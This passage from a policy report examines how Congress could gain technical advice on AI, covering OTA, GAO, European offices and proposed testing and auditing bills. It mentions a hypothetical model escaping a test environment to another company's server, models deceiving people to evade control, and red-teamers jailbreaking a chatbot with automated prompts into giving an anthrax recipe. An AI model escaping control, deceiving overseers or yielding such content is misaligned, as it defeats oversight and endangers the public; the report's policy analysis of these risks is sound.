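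The dispute continued into 1988, when Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's missile defence work "pernicious and distorted", while an Associated Press headline described the agency as a "nonpartisan player". The suspicion was hard to remove for two reasons. Democrats controlled the House until January 1995, so for nearly all of OTA's existence every House committee chair who could request a study was a Democrat. And as Richard Sclove argued in a report for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, choosing which effects of a technology to study involves values even if every calculation is correct. A new office would face this problem immediately with AI. If its staff spent their first year on loss of control and left job losses or censorship until later, many members would think they had taken a side.

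Goldman thinks OTA was closed mainly because too few members ever used it, so few had a reason to defend it. The rule that sent requests through committee chairs protected the agency from 535 competing demands, but it also kept the number of users small.

### GAO's team since 2019

GAO took up technology assessment gradually. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a pilot study. After consulting congressional staff, GAO chose to study the use of biometrics, such as fingerprints and facial recognition, at the border. It consulted 35 outside experts and published the report in November 2002. Congress kept asking for more assessments in the documents that accompany its spending bills, but as of 2020 it had never given GAO specific statutory authority to do them.

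In 2019, at Congress's direction, GAO set up a separate team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. It began with 49 staff and planned to grow to 140. Transformer reports that it has more than 100. The team writes in-depth assessments with policy options, as OTA did, and two-page explainers on new technologies for members with less time. It also helps committees oversee federal science programmes.

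GAO's April 2025 assessment of the environmental and human effects of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) found that the technology uses significant amounts of energy and water, but that companies generally do not report the details. GAO therefore had to present the effects as uncertain and offer options for getting better data. A GAO audit published that July had better data because it dealt with the government's own use of AI. At eleven selected agencies, reported uses of generative AI had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. GAO's assessors can count the agencies' uses of AI, but they know much less about what happens inside the companies that develop it.

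Kosar calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. Unlike OTA, it has no board of members from both parties to decide its programme. The president appoints GAO's head, the Comptroller General, although a congressional commission recommends the candidates and the term lasts 15 years. The culture also differs, since GAO began as an audit agency and most of its work still reviews how programmes have performed. But GAO has survived for more than a century and serves many more purposes than OTA did, so Congress is unlikely to close it over one technology report it dislikes.

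The Brennan Center proposes building on the team by adding a hub that would collect research and put members in touch with outside specialists. The hub would cost much less than a new agency and would suit questions that need answers within days. But it would rely on specialists who work mainly for someone else, and in AI that employer is often a developer.

### The 2019 review and the proposals of 2026

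Supporters and opponents of OTA both cite a 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body chartered by Congress. According to the academy's testimony, Congress wanted to know what scientific help it already had and how to improve it, "whether by means of a newly created legislative agency" or through existing ones. The academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service, creating a small office for a congressional science and technology adviser, and forming a council to coordinate the different bodies.

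The review did not evaluate reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The stated reason was that Congress had been building up the capacity of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) since 2002. The review is weak evidence against a new OTA because it took for granted the policy of relying on GAO, which OTA's supporters wanted it to question.

The latest revival bill, which came on 29 October 2026, would create a Congressional Office of Technology. Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, leads the bill, and three other Democrats and Jay Obernolte are co-sponsors. "Congress cannot continue flying blind into the future," Takano said in a release from the Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). Obernolte also leads the effort to codify the testing centre at NIST, so he evidently sees the office and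 the centre as complements.

The bill tries to correct OTA's best-known fault, its slowness. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and would coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid repeating their work. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups for up to a year. Short stays would keep the office's knowledge current, which matters in AI, but someone on leave from an AI developer has the same divided loyalty that critics see in industry-linked fellowships.

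The bill specifies no budget. The most recent request for a revived office was $6 million, or about a sixteenth of Graves's estimate. Congress gave OTA $2 million for its first year, 1974, or $8.6 million in 2019 dollars, so the new office could start smaller than the old one did. Six million dollars might pay for a small team that answers questions quickly, but it would not also pay for long studies with expert panels. Similar bills failed in earlier Congresses, and the sponsors introduced this one with about two months left in the current Congress.

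Some senators want a new committee instead. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called in September for a bipartisan select committee on AI (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked both parties' leaders for one that would begin with the next Congress, have subpoena power and recommend legislation (Office of Sen. Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, prefers a joint committee of both chambers and is most concerned about AI that automates AI research, as the title of *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) indicates. By 20 November, Senate Democrats were debating how to act quickly in the next Congress (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on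 AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

A select committee would solve a different problem from OTA. AI now falls under many committees, and a single panel could look at the whole subject and compel witnesses to attend. But its members would start with no more knowledge of test design than they have now, so they would need technical staff. Those staff would leave when the committee dissolved, unless Congress made it permanent.

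### Parliamentary offices in Europe

Several European parliaments set up their own technology assessment offices while OTA still existed and have kept them. The German Bundestag's office, TAB, dates from 1990. The Bundestag decides what TAB studies, and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology runs it under contract. The analysts therefore work on parliament's questions but are not employed by parliament or a ministry.

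TAB also provides some evidence that such offices can work quickly. According to Transformer, it published a study of ChatGPT and similar language models about six months after ChatGPT's launch, which made Germany one of the first countries with a parliamentary study of generative AI. An office that already has staff, a method and a committee waiting for the result does not need 18 months for every subject. The study covered how such models work and how they might affect fields like education, so TAB could rely on public sources and did not need access to the developer's unreleased systems.

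Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) serves both the Commons and the Lords, and its board includes members of both Houses and scientists from outside Parliament. It is best known for briefings of about four pages, which its staff write after interviewing specialists and then send to outside reviewers. A member can read one before a debate, but at that length it can do little more than explain a dispute and point to the evidence.

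At the European Parliament, a panel of members known as STOA chooses which subjects to study, and its small secretariat commissions many of the studies from universities and research organisations. This lets STOA cover a wide range of technologies without employing a specialist in each one, but it also leaves Parliament with less in-house knowledge once a contract ends.

None of the three offices tests frontier models. They are evidence that a legislature can keep its own advisers for decades, under governments of different parties. They are a less certain guide to what Congress needs, because Congress has to write its laws without a ministry's help.

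### Can the legislature see an unreleased model?

An adviser who can read only published papers will be independent but not very well informed. Congress has several legal ways to obtain evidence beyond published papers, each providing a different kind.

GAO has the strongest claim on information that the executive already holds. Federal law requires agencies to give it the records it needs to examine their work. If an agency delays, the Comptroller General can send a formal written request, which gives the agency's head 20 days to respond. If the agency still withholds the records, the Comptroller General can report the refusal to Congress and the President, and eventually sue. GAO could use this power to ask NIST for the secret terms of its testing agreements, its unpublished test results, and any record of models that developers held back. The bills to codify the centre would leave these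 facts out of its annual report.

GAO's right to records has limits. A President can shield activities he designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, which might cover parts of the classified benchmarking that the National Security Agency leads. A strict confidentiality clause, like the one in the Young and Cantwell bill, might also give NIST grounds to refuse. Suing the executive is also slow and risky. GAO sued Vice-President Dick Cheney in 2002 for records of his energy task force, lost in the trial court and did not appeal. Congress confirmed GAO's right to sue in 2017, but a case about a particular AI model could easily continue after the model has gone out of use.

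GAO has much less power over private companies. It can demand their records only where a law or an agreement gives it access, which usually means a government contract. If an agency buys a chatbot, GAO may be able to check what the agency paid for and whether the seller delivered it. It cannot demand a developer's test results for an unreleased model. This limited access left gaps in GAO's 2025 assessment, even on a fairly harmless subject such as water use.

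A revived OTA would have similar rights against the executive, as well as the power to issue subpoenas. The 1972 act requires agencies to give OTA information and technical help on request, and lets them lend it staff, so an evaluator from the centre at NIST could work there for a time. Subpoenas need a majority vote of OTA's board, whose twelve voting members are split evenly between the parties, so at least one member from each party must agree. That makes a partisan subpoena difficult, but it would also let a united party block a subpoena to a company it favoured.

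Congressional committees can already subpoena companies directly if the inquiry serves a legislative purpose. A subpoena could require a developer to hand over internal test reports, security incident records and the messages in which executives discussed a release date. These documents could settle disputes like the one reported inside OpenAI over the pace of testing. They would also let a committee compare what a company told the public with what its own testers found.

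Knowing what to ask for is difficult. A demand for "all safety documents" may produce a million pages, and a lawyer on the committee's staff may not notice that a reported score came from the version of the model with safeguards rather than the one without. A technical adviser could write a narrower demand and spot what was missing from the reply. In most committees the majority also controls subpoenas, so minority members depend on the chair's agreement or on voluntary answers.

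Obtaining the model itself would be harder still. The 1972 act refers to "books, papers, and documents", and a developer could argue in court that a model's weights are none of these. Even if Congress won, it would have to store and run the weights safely, and a theft from its computers could do more damage than the test prevented. OTA could not build a facility for this under its present statute, which forbids it to operate laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities. The act's drafters wanted an office that assessed other people's technology, and had no reason to expect that assessing a product might require a computing facility.

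The act lets OTA hire others, including companies, universities and government agencies. By contracting with an outside testing organisation, Congress could get its own results on any model that the public can use. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 could be tested without the developer's permission. Testers could repeat an evaluation that the executive had published to see whether they got the same result, which would provide a check on the centre at NIST. They could also run tests that the administration had chosen not to run, for example on deception or loss of control.

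The testers would need the developer's consent to examine an unreleased model. Some companies might agree, since a good result from a body with a bipartisan board would be valuable to them. But a company that already shares its models with the executive's centre gains little from sharing them with a second group, and doing so adds another risk of leaks. Congress could require developers by law to give its testers access, but members willing to vote for that would probably also be willing to require testing by a better-equipped body.

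## The case for mandatory testing by government evaluators or licensed auditors

The law does not require developers to submit their models to the centre at NIST for testing, and neither a permanent centre nor a revived OTA would change that. On 16 September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate's leaders to make testing a legal duty. They wanted the government, rather than AI companies, to set enforceable safety standards for the most advanced systems, and they wanted mandatory independent audits. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies. Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked for much less two years earlier, when it helped organise the industry-backed letter that asked Congress for a permanent institute.

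The coalition cited a summer of incidents involving groups of AI agents, as well as whistleblower accounts. It argued that companies had not been fully open about times they lost control of unreleased models. It saw voluntary transparency as a step forward, but one that let companies decide how much to disclose.

### What a legal duty would add

Mandatory testing would give evaluators access that a company cannot withdraw when a test threatens to embarrass it. It would also help legislators, because refusing to share a model would become a statutory violation with a date and a penalty attached. Members can ask about a violation at a hearing without knowing anything about test design.

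A testing duty can also start before a model is released. The coalition asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". A buyer or a state regulator has no influence over a model that nobody outside the company can use.

Mandatory testing may lose some of the candour that developers show a centre without enforcement powers. Supporters can reply that an inspector with a right to internal records needs less goodwill, but that right only helps with records the inspector knows to ask for.

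### Government evaluators or private auditors

Supporters of binding rules disagree about who should do the testing. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed government testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes their proposed programme at the Department of Energy, which every developer above a set level of computing power would have had to join before putting a model on the market.

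The leading House proposals of 2026 relied instead on private auditors called independent verification organisations. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) defended this choice by calling such organisations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and able to use the same technology as the companies they examine. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules, and that competing verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes would keep up better.

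The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that government testing could be faster and more independent than private assessment, because there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine. It was commenting on a blueprint for regulation from OpenAI, which assumed a new industry of private assessors. A market of auditors makes most sense when there are thousands of firms to inspect, as in accounting. To license auditors for a handful of AI companies, the government would have to write rules, vet applicants and supervise them.

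The choice between government evaluators and licensed auditors also affects what Congress can find out. GAO could request government evaluators' records, but usually not a private auditor's working papers. However, an administration could order its own evaluators to keep quiet, as officials reportedly did with the NIST centre for a time in June 2026. Silencing several private firms that have a statutory duty to report would be harder.

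### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have had the centre at NIST license auditors. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a "frontier AI framework" that sets out which risks the company will measure, what results would count as too dangerous, how it protects its model's weights, and how it decides whether to use or release a model. The company would then hire a licensed auditor to check that the framework is good enough and that the company follows it. The auditor would report to the centre, which could take away the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or used outdated methods.

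The draft authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees to auditors and large developers. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the summary describes no emergency power to stop a model. Federal and state attorneys general could seek an injunction against a company that broke the rules, and fines could reach $1 million a day.

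Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with four co-sponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described this as fast for Congress on any subject. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in two House committees.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July bill changed the scheme in several ways. The bill covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and divides developers into three tiers.

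- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model before or when deploying it, and report serious incidents.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a framework and pass a yearly compliance audit.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also keep a licensed auditor, who can see unredacted records at any time.

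These auditors judge whether a company has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk.

This standard requires a calculation that nobody can yet do well. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 4% and fails if it is 6%. The estimate of benefits would most likely come from the developer, and existing tests cannot distinguish a 4% chance from a 6% chance, so an honest auditor could either pass or fail the model.

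The bill lets the government set minimum requirements for frameworks, which is different from setting a safety standard for models. The requirements can make a company state how much a model would have to help with a cyberattack before the company would withhold it, whereas a safety standard would set that threshold.

The July bill also moved the role of regulator to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, license auditors and receive incident reports. The bill does not mention the centre at NIST. This would let the centre remain the voluntary partner described in Obernolte's separate bill to codify it, while another office enforces the law. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, also on LessWrong, objected that the Commerce Secretary would appoint this official alone, although every other Under Secretary of Commerce needs Senate confirmation.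 Senators could add a confirmation requirement to the bill in one sentence, and the hearing would let them question the country's chief AI regulator before the job begins.

Both versions also restricted the states. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws (Bullock 2026). The July bill aimed more narrowly at frontier safety laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that leaves stronger state laws in place (Targeted News Service). The revision lost her the bill's bipartisan leadership, at least for now. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026,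 *The strongest AI bills yet*).

### Who may stop a model

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An auditor who found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary finding, and that order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days, unless the Secretary made a new one. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A company that ignored an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

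In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, periodically assess each laboratory and its models, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The government would need a court decision before it could act, and it could block a model only for an imminent risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

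Commerce would have to petition a federal court for the order. The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking it. Hashim (2026) concluded in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though it had better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

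An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill reflected proposals the company had promoted openly since June. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the language overriding state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

The company had some reason to want a judge involved. Hashim describes it as the target of a capricious executive branch, and a Secretary who can halt any model on a preliminary finding can also punish a company that has annoyed the President. But preparing a detailed court case takes time, and the draft reserves the power for imminent risks. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and guards against abuse by limiting how long the order lasts. It also requires every order to be sent to Congress, so members could see whether the Secretary had used the power against one company more than others.

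Anthropic's draft would have made Congress's shortage of expertise a more serious problem, because each improvement to the rules would have needed an act of Congress. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined what makes a model safe, and the states would have lost much of their power to do so. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on auditing AI, told Hashim that anyone overriding state laws should at least create a federal regime that "can evolve in time".

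### The SAFE and MONITOR bills

One of the newest proposals, the SAFE AI Act, goes further. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy argued more modestly that companies should be able to show they have done the necessary preparation before a system goes into wide use.

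SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people or companies.

Unlike any earlier bill, the draft would let the centre at NIST require a company to limit how quickly its models' capabilities grow, or the resources that go into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this power as enough to ban fully automated AI research. To enforce a limit on growth in capabilities, the centre would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily dispute, so its work on evaluation methods would gain legal force. The centre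 would also no longer be harmless to the companies that agreed to work with it.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system in which no advanced model could be sold or released for public use without federal approval. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. Schiff had already praised the idea of putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies, and *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) argued that only legislation could make every company accept them.

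| | Who tests | When | Against what standard | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Private auditors with a licence from the centre at NIST | Continuing assessment | The developer's own framework, if it achieves "acceptable" mitigation | A court, through an injunction |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Private auditors with a licence from Commerce | Continuing, for very large developers | The same, with federal minimum requirements for frameworks | The Commerce Secretary, for 45 or 90 days at a time |
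| Anthropic's draft (October) | Private evaluators who register with Commerce | Periodically | None that the government sets | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal use and before release | Safety standards that the government sets | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Independent verification organisations | Before release | The conditions for federal approval | The federal regulator, by refusing approval |

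Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act keeps private auditors and the government's power to block a model, and still sets no binding federal safety standards. None of these proposals has become law, and only SAFE has a formal backer from each party. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

### One model under three bills

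A hypothetical developer has $8 billion in revenue and $12 billion in recent AI spending. It finishes training a model in March, and its engineers begin using the model in April to write code and run experiments. In May the model gets out of a test environment and reaches another company's server before anyone stops it. The developer fixes the fault and puts the model on sale in September. This example assumes that each law is fully in force.

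Under SAFE, a public body learns about the model in March, because government evaluators must test it before the engineers can use it. If they find that it falls short of the federal standard, the internal work has to wait. Under FRONTIER, nobody has to test it at that point. The developer's framework must explain how the company decides on internal use, and its auditor may inspect the records but need not report an ordinary result to the government. MONITOR requires approval before release, so the regulator might not examine the model until shortly before September.

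FRONTIER does require the developer to report the escape in May to the Under Secretary. The escape caused far less than $1 billion in damage, but FRONTIER counts loss of control as a critical safety incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June draft's definition left out models that deceive people to evade control, and that the July text added them. The auditor must also notify the Secretary if the escape reveals an imminent catastrophic risk. SAFE also requires incident reports, and its evaluators might be in the building when the escape happens. The company whose server the model reached could sue the developer under SAFE's liability rules.

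By September, the executive would know a good deal under SAFE and FRONTIER and would have to make a formal decision under MONITOR, but Congress might still know very little. FRONTIER requires the Secretary to send Congress each emergency order and a report every six months on the use of that power. If the Secretary issued no order in May, Congress would receive no order, and the report would not have to mention the escape. Members would first see the developer's public report on the model, which the developer can redact to protect trade secrets and security, and later a redacted version of the annual audit. GAO would report to two committees every year on the market for auditors and their independence, but not on particular models.

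Hashim and colleagues mention no duty to notify Congress in their comparison of the bills, and the SAFE sponsors' release does not list one. The sponsors could borrow one from the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity. Commerce would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious incidents. If any of the three bills included that clause, a few members would hear about the escape in May, in time to ask whether the September release was wise.

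### The auditor deadline of 31 December

The White House has moved faster than Congress on auditing. Its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, Hashim and colleagues report. This appears to set a deadline for the independent audits that six companies promised in the September pact.

A date makes that promise easier to check, since anyone can ask in January which companies have an auditor. But under the pact, the auditors report their findings to the companies' own boards. The pact sets no qualifications for auditing a frontier model, and no federal licensing scheme exists yet, so the firms that win the first contracts will help define what a safety audit is. If Congress later adopts licensing, those firms will be the obvious applicants, and lawmakers may feel pressure to write the rules around what they already do.

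A congressional committee could ask each developer in January for its contract with its auditor, and check how much the auditor may see, who can end the contract, and whether bad findings must be reported to anyone outside the company. Members would learn from the contracts what a statute needs to require. Committees can subpoena the contracts if companies refuse to provide them.

### Companies would pay their own auditors

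A long-standing weakness of private auditing is that the company being audited pays the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Anthropic's draft allows laboratories to pay their evaluators if the payment does not depend on the results. This prevents a laboratory from directly paying for a favorable result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

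The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. An auditor with five possible clients loses a fifth of its market when it loses one. Evaluators could also certify themselves under Anthropic's draft, so Bullock predicted they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

FRONTIER's sponsors can answer part of this objection. A licence gives the auditor something to lose besides the client, the bill prohibits material misrepresentations in audit reports, and GAO would look for signs of dependence every year. The June draft weakened one incentive to audit carefully by making auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, though this immunity may attract firms to a risky new business.

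The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. This funding would make evaluators less dependent on pleasing developers. But if developers still chose their evaluators, they could favour lenient ones, so the clearinghouse would need to assign evaluators itself or at least limit how long any of them could stay with one company. Industry could still bear the cost. The June draft already let the centre at NIST collect fees from large developers, and Congress could direct such fees into a common fund.

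A clearinghouse could also serve legislators directly if they gave it that task. It would know which evaluators were working on which models, and could publish that list without revealing any test results. But it would hold the same power that makes auditors dependent, so Congress would have to ask who appoints its managers and whether the administration could dismiss them.

### Too few evaluators and a long wait

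Government testing avoids the conflict over payment, but the government has to find the testers. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that a mandatory test binds companies only as far as the testing agency has the capacity to carry it out. If evaluators cannot keep up with new models, the government must either delay releases or approve models it has hardly examined, and the companies and their customers would press for approval.

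With only five laboratories to cover, a small team inside each could learn its systems well. Under SAFE, however, these teams would have a heavy workload, because they would test models before internal use as well as before release, and companies may start using improved versions of a model every few weeks. Private auditors would not remove the shortage of specialists, since they would recruit from the same pool. They could probably pay more, but that would help only if the government's problem is salaries rather than a lack of people with the skills.

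SAFE's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, because such a system takes time to build. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main duties would begin in July 2028. Laboratories release several generations of models in that time, and Hashim and colleagues call the delay "a very, very long wait".

A regulator needs time to write standards and hire people, though the Secretary would get the power to issue emergency orders almost at once. During those 18 months, the Secretary could halt a model but would have no evaluators inside the companies to identify which one was dangerous, and would have to rely on voluntary tests, company reports, intelligence and whistleblowers. FRONTIER sets a shorter deadline of 180 days for the rules on frameworks, on licensing auditors and on deciding when a modified model counts as new. Auditors can apply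 for licences only when those rules exist, so audits would start somewhat later.

Congress could shorten the wait by imposing the duties that don't require a working inspectorate first. Companies can report an escape, preserve their test records and disclose that they have begun using a new model internally without a federal standard. Those duties could begin within weeks, and the reports would help the regulator decide where to send its first evaluators.

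### Do binding rules favour large companies?

The other common objection is the cost of compliance. A developer needs lawyers, security staff and an auditor however many customers it has, so the burden is heaviest for the smallest firms. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". The objection applies most strongly to licensing, because a finished model earns nothing while its developer waits for approval under MONITOR. A large company can afford the delay, but a new competitor may run out of money.

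FRONTIER's tiers address the objection. Only developers that train a model above 10²⁶ operations have any duties, which excludes nearly every start-up, and only the very largest must keep a licensed auditor. Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the requirements that apply to all covered developers as basic transparency. The ordinary penalties are also unlikely to ruin the largest developers. A single violation lasting a year would cost up to $365 million, about 7% of revenue for a company at the $5 billion threshold.

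The tiers may exempt too many developers. The audit duties apply only to large and very large developers, defined by both high spending and high revenue, so a laboratory that had spent $15 billion of its investors' money but sold almost nothing would be exempt. It would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents, but nobody independent would check either. The computing threshold has a similar gap, because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The July bill lets the Under Secretary raise these thresholds by rule but not lower them. If a small or efficient developer builds the next dangerous model, only Congress could bring that developer under the audit requirement, and members would need someone to tell them about the model.

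## Whether public institutes can hire and pay the people they need

Every proposal for better technical advice, from a voluntary centre to evaluators inside the companies, depends on specialists willing to work for a public body. Michael Kratsios told the House Science Committee in July 2026 that the government has trouble recruiting, especially testing experts, who could easily earn more at a company. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he wanted the centre at NIST to attract talented people for "tours of duty" and agreed that this would take more money.

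### The expertise that testing requires

A testing centre needs machine-learning engineers above all. Almost any of them can run a standard test, but elicitation, which means finding out the most a model can do, takes skill. A model's score depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through a long task, so engineers have to try many set-ups before they trust a low score. They then read the record of the model's work to check whether it passed by trying every possible answer, or failed because the question was faulty. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that this record can run to hundreds of pages.

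Some engineers specialise in attacking safeguards. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at UK AISI trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips.

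An engineer can get a model to produce a recipe for a biological weapon without knowing whether it would work. A biologist has to judge that, and may need a security clearance to compare the recipe with what the government knows about real weapons. Cyber specialists design simulated networks for models to attack, and judge whether a real company's defences would have stopped the attacks. The Institute for Progress expects the US centre to build its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which already have such experts.

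Security vetting limits whom an institute can put in some roles. UK AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. But the middle levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who has just arrived from abroad can start only in a role that needs no such vetting.

Statisticians work out how many attempts a test needs and how much of a result could be luck. Testers would need roughly 140 attempts to measure a success rate of one in ten, like Kimi K3's, to within five percentage points, and somebody has to decide whether that precision is worth the computing time. Security staff protect unreleased models, confidential results and test questions, which lose their value if they leak into a developer's training data.

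The centre also needs people who can explain results to a committee. The Institute for Progress found that policymakers are rarely briefed because too few experts have time to do it, and that the briefings they do get tend to be general and sanitised. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that at first about 80% of his technical advice concerned safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, about 80% of it was spread across most of the institute's research teams. People who can advise that many teams are probably harder to replace than people who can run a test.

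A legislative office needs only some of these roles. It should have one or two engineers who have recently tested models and can tell when a report leaves out an important comparison. It also needs access to a statistician, at least one person with a security clearance, and several people who write and speak clearly. Only a testing centre needs a team to attack safeguards, staff to protect model weights, or engineers to run a computing cluster. If Congress paid an outside organisation to test models, the office would need someone who can write the contract and check the work.

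### The US centre's budget

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026. That included $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for the centre, according to a letter in which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations asked for more funding. FedScoop reported that the centre had also received $10 million in each of the two previous years. The models it tests became far more capable over the same period.

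The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal agencies' technology. The government spread the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026, raising the centre's budget to about $15 million a year. The loan was meant mainly to help agencies adopt AI safely, which is narrower than the centre's mission. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so the extra money has run out unless the government has extended it.

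The President requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models, and studies of AI progress at home and abroad. The administration prepared the request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed how quickly models' cyber abilities were growing.

Obernolte's bill to codify the centre would authorise $20 million a year. He told Kratsios that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million, the sum in the Great American AI Act draft. FedScoop says he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet know the exact figure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a procedural reason, which is that House rules stop a bill from allocating more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Both reasons may have played a part. Zoe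 Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said she would have supported the larger figure, so the obstacle was not a dispute between the parties. Even if the bill passes, a separate law would have to provide the $20 million.

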